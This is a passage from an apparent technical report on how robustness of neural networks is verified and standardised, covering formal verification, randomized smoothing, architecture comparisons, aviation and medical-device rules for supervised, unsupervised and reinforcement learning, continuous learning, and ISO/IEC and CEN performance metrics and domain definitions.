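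Within one architecture, a network's size can affect how often verification finishes in time. For a benchmark on certified training, Kaulen compared a seven-layer convolutional network with a wider version on small photographs. When each colour value could change by up to 2/255 of its full range, the wider network was more accurate on unaltered images (85.4% against 83.5%). But with 1,000 seconds for each property, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.3% of the wider network's properties, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one. At 8/255, it timed out on about 1.3% for both networks.

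The overall figure of 94% would be a misleading forecast for networks in commercial use. Participants chose the benchmarks by vote, and the winner's team proposed several, including those for vision transformers and CIFAR-100. Some proposers trained their networks to make proofs easier, and others changed the system to suit the tools. For a benchmark on database indexes, for example, they replaced a tree of several networks with one larger network because the tools could not easily handle the switch between networks. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses a recurrent or graph network, so the competition gives no success rate for either, even though at least one participating tool supports both.

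For language models, the available guarantees are weaker. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests a method on the next-word predictions of GPT-2, a transformer with 124 million parameters. The method uses a safety multiplier to allow for errors in its approximation. With a multiplier of 1.5, it certified 54% of 50 samples at a radius of 0.002, but some certificates in the experiments were false. A multiplier of 2.0 eliminated the false certificates but reduced the share of samples certified to 40%. These certificates give less assurance than an exact proof because the evidence that 2.0 is enough comes from tests.

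### Randomized smoothing and its price

Randomized smoothing works for any classifier because it doesn't depend on the arithmetic inside the model. An evaluator makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on them and counts the labels. The most frequent label becomes the output of a "smoothed" classifier. A small change to the original input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, which limits how much each label's share of the results can change.

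In the usual version the noise follows a normal distribution. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, gives the radius within which the label can't change as

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the leading label's share of the vote, and p₂ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5, p₁ is 90% and p₂ is 10%, the radius is 0.64.

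This radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. With each value scaled from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.64 spread evenly over them moves each by less than half of one brightness step out of 255. Covering a change of one full step in every value would take a radius of about 1.52. Many of the competition's properties limit the change to each value separately, so their radii aren't directly comparable with those from smoothing.

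A larger radius needs more samples. If all noisy copies receive the same label, σ is 0.5 and the evaluator wants 99.9% confidence, 100 samples support a radius of at most 0.75, and 100,000 samples support at most 1.91. According to *RRISE* (2026), the standard procedure takes up to 100,000 samples for each photograph and more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor for 50,000 photographs, or nearly two minutes each. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that most researchers have therefore tested smoothing on 1,000 images or fewer.

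The guarantee is also statistical, so a small share of certificates can be wrong. It covers only the smoothed classifier, so if a supplier certifies a model with noise and then runs it without noise, the certificate doesn't apply to the product. The smoothed version has to run the model several times for each answer, and too much noise can hide details needed for a correct answer.

Researchers are trying to reduce the computation that certification requires. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) cites methods that adjust the number of samples to the input, and work that obtained useful certificates from relatively few samples. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes certificates that require less computation but carry a "marginal" guarantee, which limits the error rate over a population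 of inputs. That may be enough for someone comparing two products, but it is less useful to someone who needs to know whether the system is robust for one particular X-ray.

Smoothing needs only the inputs and outputs of the hospital's medical-note classifier, so the hospital could use it through a supplier's interface if it could pay for thousands of queries per note. But small decimal numbers can't be added to words, so the hospital would need another kind of noise, such as randomly deleting words, and a certificate designed for that noise.

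Developers can also choose an architecture that can be certified with little computation. *LipNeXt* scales up networks whose structure guarantees a Lipschitz constant, reaching more than a billion parameters according to its title. An evaluator can calculate a certified radius for such a network from a single run, without the sampling error that affects an estimated constant.

### Convolutional networks and transformers under test

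A network can be robust to every perturbation that matters and still be too complicated for a tool to verify. Researchers have compared the measured robustness of convolutional networks and transformers, mostly on images, but the results depend heavily on the models' training.

The most carefully matched comparison is from 2021. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that Bai and colleagues trained a transformer and a convolutional network of similar capacity (DeiT-S and ResNet-50) with the same settings and data augmentation. The two resisted adversarial attacks equally well once the convolutional network had the transformer's training recipe. The transformer remained better on corrupted photographs, unusually difficult photographs and images with altered textures, an advantage Bai and colleagues attributed to self-attention.

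Transformers also did better in later work on CLIP, a family of OpenAI models trained to match images with captions. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares versions that OpenAI trained on the same dataset and finds transformers substantially better than convolutional networks on both clean and corrupted images. The models also differ in size and input resolution, and the paper contradicts itself on whether higher resolution helps. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) compares CLIP models that are more closely matched, by pre-training method and approximate size, and again finds transformers generally more robust.

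The same paper also varies the training while keeping the architecture the same. It compares CLIP with DINOv2, which was trained only on images, using transformers of the same design and size. The scores below are averages on the DivergenceRadius measure, where lower means more robust.

| Perturbation | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.084 | 0.038 |
| Defocus blur | 0.108 | 0.146 |

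Under JPEG compression, CLIP's score is more than twice DINOv2's, but DINOv2 does worse under blur. A tester who knew only that both models were transformers could not have predicted either result.

Other comparisons give convolutional networks equal or better results. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests models adapted to a new task with training against attacks. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, was the best model overall, and convolutional designs came first on every dataset. Training had a large effect here too, with the best score 61% higher after long fine-tuning of the whole network than after short fine-tuning. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) uses images reduced to dots or line segments and includes only models trained on one standard dataset. Convolutional networks recognised 32.5% of the objects and transformers 31.2%, a difference that was not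 statistically significant.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports that transformers generally have an advantage, though EfficientNet, a convolutional design, can match them. It finds no correlation between robustness and the number of parameters.

Transformers lost their advantage against attacks under equal training but kept their advantage on corrupted images in the matched comparison of 2021. Later results are too mixed to show that this advantage extends to every kind of change. They also concern images, so they are weak evidence about language or sensor data.

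### Different evidence or different requirements

These findings support using different kinds of evidence for different architectures. An evaluator may be able to prove robustness for a small ReLU network but have to rely on smoothing or targeted tests for a large transformer. The findings give little support for requiring different levels of robustness. If the hospital's system mislabels a patient's note, the patient suffers the same delay whether the model is a transformer or a convolutional network, so the acceptable error rate should be the same.

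ReluSplitter, one of the VNN-COMP benchmarks, rewrites a network as another that computes the same function but has more undecided ReLUs. The rewritten network is harder to verify but equally robust, because it gives the same answer as the original to every input. If a standard set a stricter robustness threshold for networks that are hard to verify, it would treat these two differently for no benefit to the user.

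One objection to varying the required evidence by architecture is that it rewards developers for choosing models that are harder to verify. If small networks need proofs while large transformers need only tests, choosing a transformer saves work. A standard could reduce this advantage by requiring every developer to report whether the evidence is a proof, a statistical certificate or a test result, what share of inputs it covers, and how many verification attempts were inconclusive. For some uses, a committee might decide to accept only a proof. That rule would apply to everyone, but in practice it would exclude many large models. The committee would have to justify it by the consequences of failure.

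Some of the details that need to be reported depend on the architecture. For a recurrent network, the evaluator has to state the longest sequence that the proof covers, and for a graph network, whether connections can change. With smoothing, the report has to give the amount of noise and confirm that the deployed system uses it. If the developers simplified the network for the proof, or later change its numerical precision, they have to show that the result still applies. A committee can obtain this information without a separate clause for each architecture by requiring every developer to state exactly which system and which input changes the evidence covers.

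## How standards treat different ways of learning

Developers can apply the same proof techniques to a finished network whether they trained it with labels or with rewards. The learning paradigm matters more when an assessor checks whether the model learned the right thing, because it affects what the assessor can compare the model with. The assessor may have labelled examples, only unlabelled records, or a simulator and a scoring rule. Aviation bodies limit the scope of their documents partly for this reason. Separately, standards and laws differ on whether a model may keep learning after release.

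### What an assessor can check

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes how supervised learning uses labels in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning. A cost function measures the difference between the model's output and the label, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the model more accurate.

An assessor can make the same comparison on data that developers kept out of training, but the result depends on the quality of the labels. Suppose the hospital's classifier correctly classifies 95% of notes, the clinicians mislabelled 4% of the test set, and the two sets of errors are independent. With two classes, the classifier agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.04, or 91.4%. The assessor therefore has to check a sample of the labels and assess whether the notes represent the domain.

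Labels also help to predict performance on cases that nobody has tested. If n test cases are independent and come from the same source as the cases in operation, the assessor can be 99% confident that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most

√(ln 100 / 2n)

This is a simple generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse a model can do on unseen data. For 10,000 test cases, it is about 1.5 percentage points.

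Unsupervised learning uses no labels, and according to EASA the cost function indicates only whether the model has reached a stable solution. Suppose a monitor sorts aircraft engines into two groups by vibration and temperature, each scaled from 0 to 1. Four engines have the readings (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the cost is the sum of the squared distances between each engine and the average of its group. Splitting the engines by vibration gives a cost of 1, as does splitting them by temperature, and both solutions are stable. A mechanic looking for worn bearings may need the split by vibration, but the cost can't be used to choose between the two.

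An assessor can repeat the grouping on other samples to see whether the groups persist, and can ask engineers whether the groups correspond to anything real. Both an error rate and the bound above require someone to label at least some of the engines.

In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent practises in an environment and receives positive or negative rewards for the effects of its actions. Developers often use a simulator, because trial and error with real machines is slow and can be dangerous. The assessor then has to examine both the reward and the simulator.

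Suppose a vehicle earns 100 points for reaching a target, and loses 100 for a collision and 1 for each second of travel. A short route takes 20 seconds but ends in a collision on 10% of runs, so its average score is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 − 20, or 60. A safe detour takes 60 seconds and scores 40. If training works perfectly, the vehicle will take the short route and crash on one run in ten. It will take the detour only if the penalty for a collision is more than 300 points.

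The agent can also learn unsafe behaviour if the simulator omits real conditions. A vehicle moving at 2 metres per second needs about 0.34 metres to stop on a dry floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6, and about 0.68 metres on a wet floor with half the friction. If the simulator contains only dry floors, the agent can learn to start braking half a metre before an obstacle. The vehicle will then stop in time in the simulator but hit the obstacle on a wet floor.

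EASA acknowledges that the boundaries between learning paradigms are not sharply defined, and developers often combine them. The hospital's transformer, for example, was trained first by self-supervision and then on labelled notes. If a standard covers only supervised learning, its readers have to decide whether the last stage of training alone brings such a model within its scope.

### Frozen models and continuous learning

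The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which adapts in operation. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, says the FAA's initial approvals will focus on learned AI. Developers using any of the three paradigms can freeze a model after training or let it keep learning, as these invented examples show.

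| Paradigm | Frozen before release | Learning in use |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | A classifier of medical notes with fixed weights | A spam filter that updates whenever a user marks a message |
| Unsupervised | An engine monitor with fixed groups | A monitor that recalculates its groups after every flight |
| Reinforcement | A heating controller that developers trained in a simulator and then fixed | A controller that keeps trying new settings in an occupied building |

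A frozen policy from reinforcement learning is a hard case for any rule that merges the two questions. A policy is how an agent chooses an action in each situation. Suppose developers train the wheeled vehicle's policy in a simulator, fix the weights and install it. The vehicle no longer experiments or receives rewards. Unless its software includes a random step, identical sensor readings produce the same steering command. If the policy is a neural network, ISO/IEC 24029 covers it, and an evaluator can check its stability or reachability by the usual methods.

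But freezing the weights doesn't correct a mistake in the reward or the simulator. Several commands may also be acceptable for a given sensor reading, and their value depends on what happens next. One slightly unusual command can take the vehicle to a place it rarely visited in training, where its next command may be worse. The assessor therefore needs to test complete runs as well as single inputs.

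A frozen supervised model can be much easier to check. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a function from the avionics company Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. An assessor can check such a network's outputs against those of the original algorithm. The FAA and Collins agreed on a method of compliance for this function, which has low criticality because the pilot remains in charge.

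### Scope limits in aviation

Aviation engineers give each function a development assurance level, with level A for functions whose failure would have the worst consequences. Air traffic systems have similar scales with other names. EASA uses both these levels and the learning paradigm to decide which applications it will accept.

EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper in March 2024 as guidance for applicants until formal rules exist. The paper covers supervised learning in depth, includes an initial set of objectives for unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning to a later issue. For supervised learning, EASA will not at first accept applications with machine learning components at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, it will accept only components at level D.

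EASA says it limits supervised learning because there is little operating experience with the guidance and no settled way yet to meet some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. It considers some of the methods for unsupervised learning even less mature, citing generalisation bounds, which are hard to calculate without labels. An engine monitor at level C would therefore be eligible if its developers used supervised learning but not if they used unsupervised learning, even though its failure would have the same consequences. EASA excludes the unsupervised monitor because it lacks confidence that the developers could show its error rate, not because it has set a stricter one.

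Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's initial limit more narrowly, as covering only offline supervised learning, in which all training takes place before use. Issue 2 leaves room for unsupervised learning at level D, but Bezzecchi and colleagues also explain that EASA expects strict separation between training and use, with a fixed model under configuration control. A model that updates its own weights during flight would break that separation.

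After its concept papers, EASA proposed formal rules in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The notice sets out detailed proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reports that it covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA intends to extend the framework later to reinforcement learning and other techniques. The concept papers followed the same order, starting with the techniques EASA considered most mature.

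Comments on the notice closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds draft guidance on reinforcement learning, though EASA's proposed rules still don't cover it. Comments were open until 12 August. The announcement doesn't give the assurance levels at which EASA would accept reinforcement learning components.

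SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are preparing a joint standard for machine learning, ARP6983 / ED-324. Issue 1 covers only "non-adaptive" machine learning in supervised mode, up to level C, according to slides on the seventh draft (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). This excludes supervised models that keep learning, as well as unsupervised and reinforcement learning even if the model is frozen.

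The committee presents the limits as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. It allows only offline supervised learning in order to prevent learning in operation and restrict how developers integrate a model into a larger system. The committee treats a model in use on an aircraft as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, so a model that changed every day would have to be assessed again every day.

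Publication has slipped. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which covers the working group responsible, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in Issue 2. EUROCAE also lists a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of 30 June 2027.

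| Document | Stage | Learning paradigms covered |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance, March 2024 | Supervised up to level C; unsupervised at level D |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules, November 2025; EASA's responses to comments still due in September 2026 | Supervised and unsupervised |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance, June 2026; comments closed in August | Adds reinforcement learning |
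| ARP6983 / ED-324, Issue 1 | Draft; publication target 31 December 2026 | Supervised only, with a frozen model, up to level C |

The two sets of limits don't fully match for air traffic systems. The draft standard goes up to software assurance level 2 and assurance level 3 on the scales used for these systems, but EASA's Issue 2 excludes both levels from its initial approvals. Unless one of the documents changes, a developer could follow the standard for a system at either level and find that EASA won't yet accept it.

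The wheeled vehicle's frozen policy would count as "learned" under the FAA's distinction. An aircraft component of the same kind would still fall outside Issue 1 of ARP6983 / ED-324, because its developers trained it with rewards. Postponing coverage of such components is reasonable while assessors have no agreed way to judge a reward or a simulator. A permanent exclusion would be harder to defend, because the developers of a frozen policy can supply evidence on both the reward and the simulator.

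A limit based on the learning paradigm also leaves a gap. Suppose engineers train a policy with rewards, record a million of its commands and use supervised learning to train a second network to copy them. The second network is frozen and has a label for every example, so on a literal reading Issue 1 would cover it. But any mistake in the original reward or simulator is now in the labels. To catch it, an assessor would have to check where the labels came from as well as whether the network reproduces them.

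Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has a different concern, that the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. The learning paradigm would matter less if assessors judged only the finished model, but it would still affect what they could measure. Among other characteristics, the FAA wants applicants to address precision, which is how closely the model's output agrees with the expected output in the data. A policy trained with rewards may have no expected output for each input, in which case assessors need a substitute, such as the collision rate over complete runs.

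### AMLAS and its adaptation to reinforcement learning

Another option is to keep one assurance process and change the steps that depend on the learning paradigm. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building a safety argument for a machine-learned component. Hawkins and colleagues published it in 2021 through a University of York programme. A safety argument connects a claim, such as "the vehicle detects obstacles in time to stop", to the evidence for it. AMLAS has no legal force, but Bezzecchi and colleagues list it among the sources that the ARP6983 / ED-324 committee considered.

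The method has six stages. Developers first work out which of the whole system's safety requirements depend on the learned component. They turn these into measurable requirements for the model, prepare data, train the model, verify it and put it into the system. At each stage they record evidence and explain why it supports the claim. An assessor can then trace a claim about the vehicle back to a particular dataset or test.

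*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) presents AMLAS-RL, an adaptation of AMLAS that builds the safety argument iteratively. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding with anything. The table applies the original AMLAS stages to two invented components: an obstacle detector trained on labelled photographs, and a steering policy for such a vehicle. The last column is based on how reinforcement learning works and does not list the changes in AMLAS-RL.

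| AMLAS stage | Obstacle detector (supervised) | Steering policy (reinforcement) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scope | Report obstacles in time for the vehicle to stop | Reach the target without a collision |
| 2. Model requirements | Miss at most 1 obstacle in 10,000 within 5 metres | Collide on at most 1 run in 10,000 |
| 3. Data management | Relevant, complete, accurate and balanced photographs, with correct labels | A simulator with realistic floors, sensors and obstacles, and a justified range of starting positions |
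| 4. Model learning | Choose and train a model, and record the decisions | Design and justify a reward as well, and record the designs that failed |
| 5. Model verification | Test on photographs that the developers did not use in training | Test complete runs in new scenarios, preferably in a second simulator |
| 6. Model deployment | Test with the vehicle's own camera | Compare the vehicle's behaviour on real floors with its behaviour in the simulator |

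The safety scope needs the least change, because people near the vehicle need protection from a collision however its developers trained it. Data management changes most. The detector's developers can collect a dataset and inspect it before training, but the agent produces its own data as it explores. That data depends on the simulator, the reward and the policy the agent has learned so far, so its developers can't approve all the data in advance and have to justify the process that generates it.

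The reward also makes it harder to complete the stages one after another. Suppose the developers raise the collision penalty from 100 to 400 points, and the agent switches from the short route to the detour. The detour may cross a simulated ramp that nobody has compared with the real one. The developers then have to go back to the simulator, add measurements of the ramp, retrain the agent and repeat the verification.

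This repetition can require many runs. To show with 95% confidence that collisions occur in no more than 1 in 10,000 runs, an assessor needs about 30,000 independent runs without a collision. If the developers change the reward afterwards, those results apply only to the earlier policy, and the assessor has to start again. The figure also applies only to the simulated conditions, so collision-free runs on dry floors provide no evidence about wet floors.

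### Changes after release

A model that keeps learning can improve on recent data and get worse on earlier data. Suppose a factory's monitor reports a pump as faulty when its vibration reading is above a threshold. Healthy old pumps have readings of 2, 3 and 4, and faulty ones have readings of 6, 7 and 8. The factory then buys a new type of pump that vibrates more, with readings of 5, 6 and 7 when healthy and 9, 10 and 11 when faulty.

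The monitor starts with a threshold of 5. It learns from recent readings, nearly all from new pumps, and moves the threshold to 8. The last column below shows its accuracy if new pumps supply 90% of the readings.

| Threshold | Correct on old pumps | Correct on new pumps | Accuracy on recent readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, before the update | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 70% |
| 8, after the update | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 95% |

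The updated monitor now misses all three faulty old pumps, but anyone who checked only recent accuracy would approve the update. No single threshold works for both types, so the developers need to give the monitor the pump type as an input or keep separate thresholds. Neural networks can fail in the same way when training on new data changes weights needed for earlier cases. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

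The December 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 sets different duties for frozen and continuously learning networks. For a frozen network, the organisation has to regularly collect data from actual use and check robustness against the thresholds from the original validation. For a network that keeps learning, it has to assess the updated network on both the updated and the previous data distributions, and record the results. This distinction by requirement applies whatever the learning paradigm. For a neural network doing the pump monitor's job, the assessment on the previous data distribution would reveal the failure on old pumps.

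The draft leaves several choices to the organisation. The clause on continuous learning requires an assessment but, unlike the clause on frozen networks, does not refer to the original thresholds. An organisation could record "3 of 6" and keep the update without breaching that clause, although other provisions of the draft might prevent it. If the organisation has planned a full re-evaluation, it must repeat the initial verification and validation.

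"Previous" is also open to interpretation. Suppose accuracy on the original data falls by 2 percentage points with each of ten updates. An organisation that compares each version only with the one before may never notice the total loss of 20 points. Keeping a fixed test set from the first release would prevent this.

How often a system is assessed depends on the organisation's risk assessment, not on the number of updates. A network that updates every hour could therefore run for days in untested versions. For high-risk uses, it is safer to train the updated network separately and put it into service only after it passes the assessment.

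US medical-device law allows a similar arrangement. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a device. Since 2022, the law has exempted changes from this requirement if they follow a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has authorised in advance. In guidance finalised in December 2024 for devices with AI functions, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

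If the FDA regulated the hospital's classifier as a device, the supplier might plan to retrain the model every three months on new notes. The protocol could require at least 94% accuracy on both the latest notes and a fixed set from the first release, and require the supplier to keep the old version if the new one fails either test. The supplier could then release each successful update without another submission. A change outside the plan, such as using the classifier for patients at home, could require a new submission.

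A plan can cover modifications made by people or automatically by software. It can therefore include continuous learning, but only if the manufacturer can specify and test the changes beforehand, which favours updates within narrow limits. The learning paradigm affects the tests, but not whether a manufacturer can use a plan. For a policy trained with rewards, the protocol might need a fixed set of simulated runs instead of a fixed set of labels.

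Article 15 of the EU AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, covers continuous learning. Providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop and requires suitable measures against it.

Such a loop could arise in the hospital. Suppose 1,000 urgent notes arrive, and the classifier marks 900 as urgent and 100 as routine. Clinicians check only the notes marked urgent, and the hospital stores every unchecked label as correct. The next training set contains 100 urgent notes labelled "routine", and the updated model may miss more notes like them. The hospital's records would show no missed urgent notes. Testing on both old and new data wouldn't reveal the problem if both sets were labelled this way. The hospital could break the loop by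 having clinicians check a random sample of the notes marked routine.

The EU AI Act has a counterpart to the FDA's predetermined change control plans. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the initial assessment don't count as substantial.

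These provisions are hard to apply to periodic retraining. The hospital's supplier might freeze the classifier for a year, retrain it on that year's labels and release a new version. The model never learns while in use, but the 100 mislabelled notes still affect the next version, as they would under continuous learning. Article 15 doesn't make clear whether such a system "continues to learn". This question doesn't arise under an FDA plan, which covers the modification itself, whether the supplier makes it once a year or the software makes it every night.

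## Tasks and operating conditions

Besides the model, a robustness figure depends on the choice of performance measure, the inputs the system is meant to handle (the domain) and the hardware and software it runs on (the platform). A buyer learns little from the claim that "the classifier loses 3 points in fog" unless the developer also states what the points measure, how thick the fog was and which processor ran the test. Standards assign measures by task but leave most decisions about the domain and the platform to the organisation.

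### Measures for each kind of task

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (ISO/IEC TS 4213, 2022) describes a five-step assessment. The evaluator determines the classification task, specifies the metrics for it, runs the evaluation, collects the outputs and generates the results. The metrics differ between binary classification (two classes), multi-class classification (one of several classes) and multi-label classification (any number of labels per item).

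For binary classification, the evaluator counts true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN), and calculates

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a factory uses a classifier to find cracked parts. It tests the classifier on 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show a crack, and repeats the test in dim light.

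| | Bright light | Dim light |
|---|---|---|
| Cracks found (TP) | 90 | 60 |
| Cracks missed (FN) | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms (FP) | 30 | 30 |
| Sound parts passed (TN) | 870 | 870 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 93% |
| Precision | 75% | 67% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

If the factory allows a drop of 4 points, the classifier passes on accuracy, which drops by 3 points, but fails on recall, which drops by 30. ISO/IEC warn that accuracy can be inappropriate when one class is much larger than the other. In this example, a classifier that never reported a crack would be 90% accurate in any light.

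Multi-label tasks raise a similar problem. Suppose a classifier can attach four labels to each street photograph and always gets exactly one wrong. Its Hamming loss, the share of individual labels that are wrong, is 25%, but its exact match ratio, the share of photographs with every label right, is zero. TS 4213 includes both measures.

ISO/IEC confirmed TS 4213 (2022) in 2025, so it remains current, but ISO/IEC plans to replace it with an International Standard. The draft, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), adds regression, clustering and recommendation. ISO/IEC registered it as a Draft International Standard on 29 May 2026, and members were considering it in the enquiry phase by June. TS 4213 concerns machine learning, but the draft's abstract refers to "AI models", so the new standard might also cover a classifier made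 of hand-written rules.

The draft of Part 3 of ISO/IEC 24029 refers readers to TS 4213 for measures of classification, regression, clustering and recommendation, but the 2022 edition of TS 4213 covers only classification. Until the broader replacement appears, a team that follows this reference for a regression network won't find the measures it needs.

A separate project, ISO/IEC 23282, covers language tasks. It has also reached the DIS stage, and DIN issued a bilingual German and English version on 4 September 2026. According to the contents list in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the draft first assigns measures to general task patterns and then covers individual tasks, including language identification, machine translation and code generation. The table gives examples of some of these patterns.

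| Pattern | Example | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Categorisation | Sorting medical notes by urgency | Accuracy, precision, recall, F1 |
| Identification | Recognising a speaker's voice | Equal error rate, at the setting where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent |
| Forming sets | Grouping documents by topic | Purity, the share of items that belong to the main topic of their group |
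| Ranking | Ordering search results | Precision@K, the share of relevant items among the first K |
| Sequence generation | Transcribing speech or translating a text | Word error rate; BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference text |

None of the headings names an architecture. Evaluators can also use the draft's protocols for human ratings when a text has no single correct version.

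CEN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), numbered prEN 18281, applies the same approach to computer vision. CEN submitted the draft for enquiry in March 2026, and the catalogue lists March 2027 as the expected publication date. CEN organises evaluation by task because a task determines which methods are suitable without tying them to one use case or dataset. It warns that a single universal metric would give misleading or meaningless results.

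An object detector draws a box around each object, and the evaluator has to decide which boxes count as correct before calculating F1. The usual test is intersection over union, the area that the predicted and correct boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose both boxes measure 10 by 10 pixels and the predicted one is 3 pixels too far to the right. They share 70 pixels and cover 130, a ratio of 0.54. If the error grows to 4 pixels, the ratio falls to 0.43. At the typical threshold of 0.5, only the first box counts as correct. If a detector found every object with this 3-pixel error, a vibrating camera that shifted each box one pixel further would reduce F1 from 1 to 0.

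Distance estimation requires a choice between error measures. Suppose two networks estimate the distance of objects at 5 and 100 metres. The first estimates 6 and 100 metres, and the second estimates 5 and 105. The first has the lower root mean square error (0.7 metres against 3.5), which gives large errors extra weight, but the second has the lower average relative error (2.5% against 10%). CEN considers relative error appropriate where users can tolerate larger errors at long range, as they might in a parking aid.

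CEN also requires users to apply a correction when a metric is sensitive to unbalanced test data. One option is balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each class. The crack detector's balanced accuracy drops from 93.3% to 78.3%, which the factory could hardly have overlooked.

These metrics measure performance at one point in time under defined test conditions, and CEN says they don't guarantee stable performance elsewhere. The draft still refers readers to prEN 18229-2 for robustness, although CEN/CENELEC have moved that subject to Part 5.

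### Describing the domain

ISO/IEC 24029-2 defines a bounded domain as one with a finite number of possible inputs. Digital photographs of a fixed size form a bounded domain because each pixel has a limited number of possible values. English sentences do not, although a developer can set a maximum length.

A bounded domain can be far too large to test exhaustively. If the hospital's classifier accepts notes of up to 2,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible word sequences has about 9,400 digits. Evaluators can use the bounds to decide where to sample, and users can use them to see which inputs the evidence covers.

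ISO/IEC require clearly defined attributes but only recommend that the description be sufficient for the system to do its task, so a developer could meet the requirement with a clear description that omits something important. For the face detector in Part 2, for example, a description limited to the size and visible share of a face would omit the camera angle, but performance also degrades when the camera looks from too far above or below. ISO/IEC also recommend, but don't require, that training data be representative of the data expected in use.

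Engineers who build automated vehicles use a related term, the operational design domain (ODD), for the conditions in which they designed the vehicle to operate, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. Aviation engineers also use the term, with attributes such as altitude, airspeed and visibility. An ODD describes conditions in the world, while a domain in ISO/IEC 24029 is a set of inputs to a network, so developers have to translate one into the other.

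Suppose an automated shuttle bus has an ODD that allows it to operate only in daylight, without rain and at up to 30 kilometres an hour. After a shower, the weather is within the ODD again, but drops on the lens still blur the images that the camera network receives. If the developers tested only with clean lenses, the network would be receiving inputs that nobody had tested, even though the bus was within its ODD.

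The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 describes two ways to find such conditions. In a top-down process, the evaluator divides the intended domain into factors, such as weather, lighting and road conditions for an autonomous vehicle. In a bottom-up process, the evaluator collects failures from real use and works back to the conditions that caused them. A purely top-down list could easily omit the wet lens, which field data would reveal.

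The draft also requires tests of individual perturbations, wherever possible, and of meaningful combinations. Four kinds of weather, three levels of light and five road surfaces make 60 combinations, so a test set of 2,000 images has only about 33 for each. Even if the network made no mistakes on one combination's 33 images, its true error rate for that combination could be nearly 9% at 95% confidence. An organisation may divide the domain into regions, but has to justify the division and assess each region against its own threshold. Merging regions gives larger samples but can hide a failure in one of them.

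### German and Austrian German

ISO/IEC illustrate the difference between in-domain and out-of-domain robustness with a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. In-domain robustness concerns unusual inputs within the intended domain, such as recordings with background speech, recordings from a poor microphone, corrupted files and English technical terms that have become part of German. Out-of-domain robustness concerns inputs that typically occur outside that domain, such as Austrian German, which has some different words and pronunciations.

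An evaluator can choose Austrian German as the only alternative domain, add Swiss German, or include every form of German outside the intended one. Testing the recogniser on Austrian speakers can help a company decide whether to use it in Vienna, but doesn't mean the developers designed it for them. If it gets 6% of words wrong for speakers from Germany and 14% for Austrians, the developer can publish both figures without claiming that 14% is acceptable.

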